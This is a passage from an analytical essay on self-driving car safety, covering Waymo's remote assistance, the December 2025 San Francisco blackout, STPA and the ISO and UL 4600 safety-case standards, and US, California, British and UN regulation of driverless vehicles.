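| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | US centres, number not given |

Waymo declined to give Markey its ratio of assistants to cars, but the figures in its letter, including a fleet of over 3,000, work out to about one assistant for every 43 cars, or one for every 17 that are moving. Waymo says answers take "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car usually resolves the problem before the answer arrives.

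The companies and Koopman disagree about whether safety depends on the assistants. Aurora (2026) told Markey that its trucks should stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Koopman responds to such claims by arguing that assistants are part of the safety system because they make decisions the car can't make confidently, such as whether a traffic light is red.

The companies also say that their cars can reject unsafe advice. This is plausible when the car has independent evidence of the danger, as in Waymo's example of a car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. But a car that requests help because it can't interpret a scene may have no basis for rejecting a wrong answer. In Michigan, for example, an assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that a stopped school bus had no active signals. Koopman's view is more convincing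 for such questions.

Markey's office also objected to delays in the connection, which average 150 milliseconds each way for Waymo's US centres and 250 for those abroad. It cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But Waymo's assistants don't steer, and an extra tenth of a second matters little when a person needs several seconds to answer. Delays are a bigger concern for Tesla, whose assistants can drive the car, though only slowly and from a standstill.

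Requests for help also give engineers examples of unfamiliar situations before anyone gets hurt, although engineers still patch the system incrementally. Motional told Markey that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, and that improvements to the car had cut this share to about 6%. If all other requests stayed equally common, requests about obstacles fell by more than 99%. They may have fallen less if other requests became more common.

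### When stopping is dangerous

When a self-driving car can't continue, it should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, which is usually a stop, preferably outside the traffic lanes. Stopping in a freeway lane can be more dangerous than driving on, because a driver approaching at 65 mph needs roughly 100 metres to react and stop.

Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained assistant clear a blocked lane by prompting the stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it reaches the shoulder. By February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. Tesla's remote driving can also clear a blocked lane, but it gives the assistant direct control of the car.

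Leaving the lane is not always right either, as when Cruise's car pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath. The car has to understand its surroundings to choose between stopping at once and moving aside, but it may already have failed to understand them.

A stationary car can also harm people by blocking the way. San Francisco argued in a legal filing, published by its transport agency SFMTA, that driverless cars had impeded first responders more than 50 times by August 2023. On 1 March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) cited the incident as evidence that remote supervision has limits when a car or the public needs urgent help.

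### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go and waited for the answer.

Waymo (2026) gave its fullest account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. It detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon, and its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, around sunset, the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above the usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and told its cars to park or return to their depots. It resumed service the next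 day, except where the power was still out.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the company logged as needing outside help. One car could stop several times, so the number of stalled cars was lower than the 1,500-plus given in some reports. Waymo said some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the other cars, just over 60 in all.

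The delays affected emergency crews. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county transport authority (SFCTA), reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported from a city hearing in March that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

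A simple model shows how the service could work for hours and then fail quickly. Suppose N cars each drive for Z minutes between questions, and the assistants can answer μ questions a minute. Once questions come in faster than that, the average wait is about

$$W=\frac{N}{\mu}-Z$$

Assistants who can give 40 answers a minute can keep up with a hypothetical fleet of 300 cars if each car drives for ten minutes between questions. If the cars drive for only five minutes between questions, the average wait rises to 2.5 minutes. If each answer also takes twice as long because the scenes are confusing, the wait reaches ten minutes. A modest change can therefore cause a long queue. The waiting cars also block traffic, which can lead to more requests.

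Assistants may not clear such a jam by answering requests in order. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the company handles each car separately.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That distinction is not so clear, because Waymo had programmed the cars to request the confirmations that overwhelmed its staff. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced these checks out of caution during early deployment and was now adapting them to its larger fleet.

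### What Waymo changed

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces their requests for help. Chinmay Jain, its director of product management, said the cars would not need to contact an assistant at a dark signal during a regional outage (Wang, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). An alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner.

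These changes should help in another blackout, but they also remove a check by assistants. Waymo points out its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. If 7,000 crossings produced no collisions, the rule of three would put the collision rate below about one in 2,300 crossings, with 95% confidence. But assistants had confirmed some of those crossings, so the total is weaker evidence about cars that cross without asking.

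Waymo also said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it gave the city no numbers. The fire and emergency departments wanted their "avoid the area" notices to go straight into Waymo's software, but Waymo would not commit to that at the hearing. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance. California had already passed a law that took effect in July 2026. It requires an emergency phone line and a two-way voice link in each driverless car, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. A person must answer the line within 30 seconds.

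The alert and the blackout marker deal with dark traffic signals, but an earthquake would raise other problems too. Zoox described a more general safeguard to Markey, in which it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, brings in more assistants or makes fewer cars available. This should work whatever causes a surge in requests for help, provided Zoox acts before a queue forms and the cars can get off the road. An earthquake could also cut the connection between cars and assistants. In conference slides, Koopman (2026) argues that the cars must remain safe even in a communications blackout.

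### Driving in fewer places

A company can reduce its need for help by narrowing the operational design domain. Waymo did this when it kept its cars out of areas still without power. Like keeping the cars off freeways, this also avoided problems nobody had listed. Koopman believes robotaxis can do without remote assistants only under very tight limits of this kind.

The limit must also cover cars already on the road. When a blackout or flood begins, the company has to get them out of the area or park them where they won't block anyone. Waymo had hundreds of cars to deal with in San Francisco, and the outage also affected some of its own facilities.

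The number of trips lost to a limit depends on how often the excluded conditions occur. Suppose heavy rain accounts for 2% of Waymo's trips and 10% of its injury crashes. Suspending service in heavy rain would cancel about 8,000 of its 400,000 weekly trips and prevent a tenth of its injury crashes. But most of those passengers would still travel, often with a human driver. Waymo's crash rate in heavy rain would be five times its average, but still about 10% below the human benchmark, because its average is 82% below that benchmark. Human drivers probably crash more in heavy rain too. The suspension could therefore improve Waymo's record without making the city's streets safer.

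A limit is easier to justify when the company doesn't know how its cars perform in the excluded conditions, or when one event could leave hundreds of them blocking the streets.

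## Arguing that the whole system is safe before it drives

A power cut in a large city is easy to foresee, so Waymo could have asked in advance what would happen when hundreds of its cars sent questions to the same few assistants. Safety engineers try to ask such questions methodically, traditionally by working out how each part of a machine could break and what would follow. That method would have revealed little about the San Francisco blackout, because the cars mostly did what Waymo had designed them to do.

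Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents that can happen even when every part works. She treats an accident as a failure of control, so analysts using STPA study who or what gives each command, what information the command is based on, and when it would be dangerous.

### A stopped school bus, step by step

The following example is an illustration and comes from neither Waymo nor Leveson. Analysts start with the loss they want to prevent, here a driverless car injuring or killing a child near a school bus. They then name the hazard, a state that could lead to that loss. Here the hazard is the car moving past a stopped bus while children may be crossing.

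Next they map who controls what. The driving software controls the brakes, based on what its perception networks detect. A remote assistant can influence the software, based on pictures from the car. Managers decide which software to release and where the cars may drive, based on test results and incident reports.

For each command, the analysts ask whether it could be dangerous to leave it out, to give it at all, to give it too early or too late, or to end it too soon or too late. If so, they look for possible causes and write a requirement to prevent them.

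| Who acts | Dangerous action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Does not stop for the bus | A truck hides the flashing lights | Treat a stopped school bus as loading until the car has a clear view of its signals |
| Driving software | Ends the stop while the bus's stop arm is out | Another goal outranks waiting | Let only an imminent collision end the wait early |
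| Remote assistant | Tells the car that active signals are off | An unclear picture, or pressure to answer fast | Show recent video, and keep the car stopped while its own sensors detect the arm |
| Managers | Release software that sets off too early | Tests end once the car has stopped | Run each test until the bus has folded in its arm |
| Managers | Keep cars near school buses after repeated violations | Nobody has decided how many violations are too many | Set a limit in advance, beyond which the cars must avoid bus stops |

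An analyst who asked whether a stop could end too soon could have identified the defect Waymo reported, in which a car waits and then sets off again. The analyst wouldn't have needed to know about the feature that made cars clear the way for buses. Finding the cause would have been harder, because that feature became dangerous only after Waymo changed another part of the software.

Anyone who fills in such a table after the Austin violations already knows what happened, so the example doesn't show that STPA would have prevented them. A fairer test would give the same task to analysts who had never heard of the violations.

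The analysts also need to check whether the requirements create new hazards. A car that treats every stopped school bus as loading could wait for hours behind an empty one and block an ambulance. They would have to repeat the analysis to cover that loss.

### When every part works as designed

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares the main standards that developers use for this work. The older standard, ISO 26262, covers harm from malfunctions and is based on the implicit assumption that a car that works exactly as designed will be safe. That assumption failed in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's tracking history, as it was designed to.

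ISO 21448 covers this gap. Its subject is "safety of the intended functionality", meaning safety from dangers caused by incomplete requirements or by the technical limits of the sensors and software. Engineers divide possible scenarios into four groups, shown here with examples from the school-bus case.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Engineers know that the car misjudges a bus partly hidden by a truck | Tests show that the car waits for a bus in plain view |
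| Unknown | Nobody has noticed that a new release makes the car set off early | The car would handle a bus design that nobody has tested |

Engineers fix the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and test drives. Waymo's school-bus defect was an unknown hazard until engineers traced it in October 2025. The November update should then have made it a known scenario that the car handles safely.

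Under ISO 21448, developers should reduce the remaining risk to a reasonable level before release. Koopman and Widen doubt that this is always possible, because if rare hazards have a heavy tail, too many of them could remain unknown. Dividing scenarios into groups gives engineers a reason to look for failures that have not happened, though it does not help them estimate the residual failure rate.

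### The safety case

Developers who follow UL 4600, a standard written specifically for autonomous vehicles, write a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Koopman led the writing of the standard's first draft, so he is not a neutral judge of it. The standard has long lists of things to consider and recommends adding up the risks of the whole system instead of judging each one separately.

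The main claim about school buses might be that the cars wait for them at least as reliably as careful drivers do. This depends on smaller claims that the car recognises an active bus and stays stopped, that assistants answer correctly, and that the company notices failures quickly. Test results might support the claims about the car, while the claim about assistants would need records of their answers.

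UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements used to check whether the claims still hold once the cars are in service. Suppose, with invented numbers, that assistants answer 2,000 school-bus questions a month and the safety case assumes that at most one answer in 1,000 is wrong. The company should expect an average of no more than two wrong answers a month. Seven in one month would make the assumption hard to defend, because the chance of seven or more is only about 0.5% even at the highest error rate the assumption allows.

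The assistant's wrong answer about a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows how a failure can cast doubt on the safety argument as well as the code. A narrow repair would give assistants clearer questions about school buses. But Waymo's assistants also confirmed whether it was safe to cross at dark traffic signals, so any claim that relied on their accuracy would need to be checked again. Engineers would have to find out whether the mistake came from the picture, the wording of the question or the assistant's training, and which other answers had the same weakness.

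Reopening the argument need not lead to a change every time. A May 2026 proposal for guidance on the UN's automated driving rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, calls for a safety analysis of every occurrence but accepts that some will need no corrective action. This seems sensible because a hurried patch can introduce new faults. But a careless company could easily use this exception to close an inquiry, so it matters who reviews the decision to take no action.

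### How Waymo decides that it is ready

Waymo has published its methods for deciding when a system is ready. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) summarises a version in which Waymo defines hazards and acceptance criteria for several layers of the system, covering the design of the hardware and software, the car's driving behaviour, and its operation in service. Safety is at first a prediction, and confidence in it should grow as evidence accumulates. Waymo uses a separate procedure, the Case Credibility Assessment, to judge whether the safety argument and its evidence deserve trust.

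After release, Waymo monitors whether its cars still match the measurements that justified their approval, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). In the 2025 school bus case, this monitoring worked better than the checks before release, which let the faulty software reach most of the fleet.

A published method lets outsiders judge how Waymo reasons, but they can't check a particular conclusion without the evidence behind it, such as the test results for the August 2025 release. An independent auditor would need that evidence too, because an auditor who saw only the procedures could approve all of them and still miss a faulty release.

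### More than average risk

Developers often argue that a car is safe because it causes less harm overall than human drivers do. Koopman and Widen say this test is inadequate on its own. They imagine a system that halves all road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. In a city with 100 road deaths a year, including 15 pedestrians, the total would fall to 50 because deaths among everyone else would drop from 85 to 20, but pedestrian deaths would rise to 30.

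They propose defining acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints. These would usually include lower total risk. Others could forbid a system from shifting danger onto particular groups, breaking traffic laws by design or obstructing emergency crews. Under this definition, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would not excuse driving past school buses, even if no child was hurt.

Koopman and Widen are right that an average can hide a serious fault. NHTSA already follows a similar principle, and has historically pursued specific defects without weighing them against a vehicle's overall safety. But a strict constraint can also lead to more deaths. If a regulator banned the imaginary fleet, 50 more people would die each year, so it would be better to make the developer fix the danger to pedestrians than to keep the fleet off the road for good.

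One of their examples is weaker. They note that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. But they acknowledge that the district has some of the busiest emergency services in the country, so we would expect more incidents there even if robotaxis behaved the same everywhere. A fair comparison would need the number of emergency calls and robotaxi trips in each district.

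### What regulators require

| Rules | Before driverless service | After it starts | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Manufacturer certifies its own compliance with vehicle standards | Crash reports, investigations and recalls | In force, with no standard for how an automated system drives |
| California | Permits, staged testing and a safety case | Incident data, police notices and operating limits | Adopted on 28 April, with some provisions phased in |
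| Britain | Government authorisation | Monitoring, penalties and incident investigations | Act passed in 2024, full system planned for 2027 |
| UN Regulation 185 | Approval by a national authority | Monitoring and incident reports | Awaiting the end of an objection period |

A school-bus violation without a collision falls outside federal crash reporting, which may help explain why NHTSA first acted on the Atlanta incident after a media report. The agency now wants to set tests for particular driving skills. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), agency head Jonathan Morrison said the aim was for a manufacturer to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle passes. The federal rulemaking agenda, on an Office of Management and Budget site, scheduled the first formal request for comments for October 2026. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes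 Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) did not include that request in its 19 November list of the agency's recent actions.

US law makes it difficult to turn a safety case into a vehicle standard. Federal standards must be "stated in objective terms", as Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* points out, but a reviewer has to judge whether a safety case is convincing. An objective test could check that a car stays stopped until a school bus folds in its arm. But developers can train a car for a test they know in advance, and passing it would show little about how the car handles situations the test leaves out.

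The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would require a safety case from each manufacturer and raise the number of exempt vehicles a company may deploy from 2,500 to 90,000. It passed a House subcommittee 12 to 11 in February, according to Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026). Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that companies would not routinely have to submit their safety cases to the government, Smart Cities Dive reported. If nobody outside the company reads the safety cases, the requirement is not much stronger than self-certification.

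A separate highway bill would require a safety case for driverless trucks, including a hazard analysis and evidence that a truck recognises school buses, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*. The full House had not voted on the bill by about the start of December, and Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026) predicted that the next Congress would take up the issue.

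California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) reads the safety cases itself and may hire outside experts to help. Each case must cover at least 14 subjects, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026). A company must also test each type of car for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

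Those miles prove very little. By the rule of three, 100,000 miles without an injury crash would show only that the rate is below 30 per million miles, about eight times Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. The safety case therefore has to provide most of the evidence. Companies need a new permit decision for seven kinds of change, such as a different level of automation or new operating days, which reopens the safety case. A software release introduced Waymo's school-bus defect, so it matters whether routine releases can also lead the DMV to review the safety case again.

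In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. It makes an authorised company responsible for how the car drives and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. It also makes it a crime to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information. As of June 2025, the government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

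The UN's vehicle standards forum approved its automated driving rules in June 2026. Manufacturers would need audited safety management systems, like the one Uber planned after the Tempe crash, and their vehicles would have to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. But countries have six months from 30 July to object to Regulation 185, so it cannot take effect before late January 2027 (United Nations, 2026). More than a fifth of the parties would have to object to stop it.

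The US belongs to a parallel agreement under which each country decides whether to adopt the rules. The law firm Sidley wrote in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the US almost certainly would not copy them into its own law. The draft for that agreement includes broad requirements, such as that the system's driving must not cause a collision, but no numerical limits, so much depends on how strictly national officials judge a manufacturer's safety argument.

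### Safety on paper

A bad safety case can be worse than none, because people may stop looking for danger. In September 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire after refuelling in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a recently completed safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that it had missed the key dangers. Those responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise.

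Self-driving companies could make the same mistake with their own mileage. An engineer who begins with 100 million good miles may look for evidence that the next release is safe instead of ways it could fail. Under UL 4600, the company also has considerable freedom to define "safe" in its own safety case. A sceptical outside reviewer offers some protection, provided they can demand evidence and refuse approval.

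The evidence from civil aviation is more encouraging. The US Federal Aviation Administration credits the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint effort with industry, with helping to cut the risk of death on US airlines by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The team began by studying past accidents and choosing measures against whole classes of them, such as crashes into terrain. It later used data from ordinary flights to look for hazards before they caused accidents. But aircraft and training also improved over that period, and there was no comparison group, so it's impossible to tell from the 83% figure how much looking for hazards in advance helped and how much learning from accidents did.

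### The case for learning on the road

As Reason explained, supporters of faster deployment argue, like Kalra, that introducing self-driving cars sooner would save lives. Delay can do a lot of harm if the cars are already good. Waymo has 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than its human benchmark. At four million miles a week, keeping its cars off the road would mean about 12 more injury crashes a week, if humans drove the same miles and crashed at the benchmark rate.

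The argument is much weaker for a company whose cars have no record, because it assumes what the safety case is supposed to establish. Suppose a new fleet has twice the human rate of injury crashes. After two million miles it would have had about 15, seven or eight more than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and regulators would still have only about a three-in-four chance of detecting the difference at the usual confidence level.

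Some hazards will appear only on public roads, so a new company can't avoid this risk completely. It can start with safety drivers and a few cars, and decide in advance which results would make it stop. In a safety case written before the first trip, it would also list the assumptions that this early driving is meant to test.
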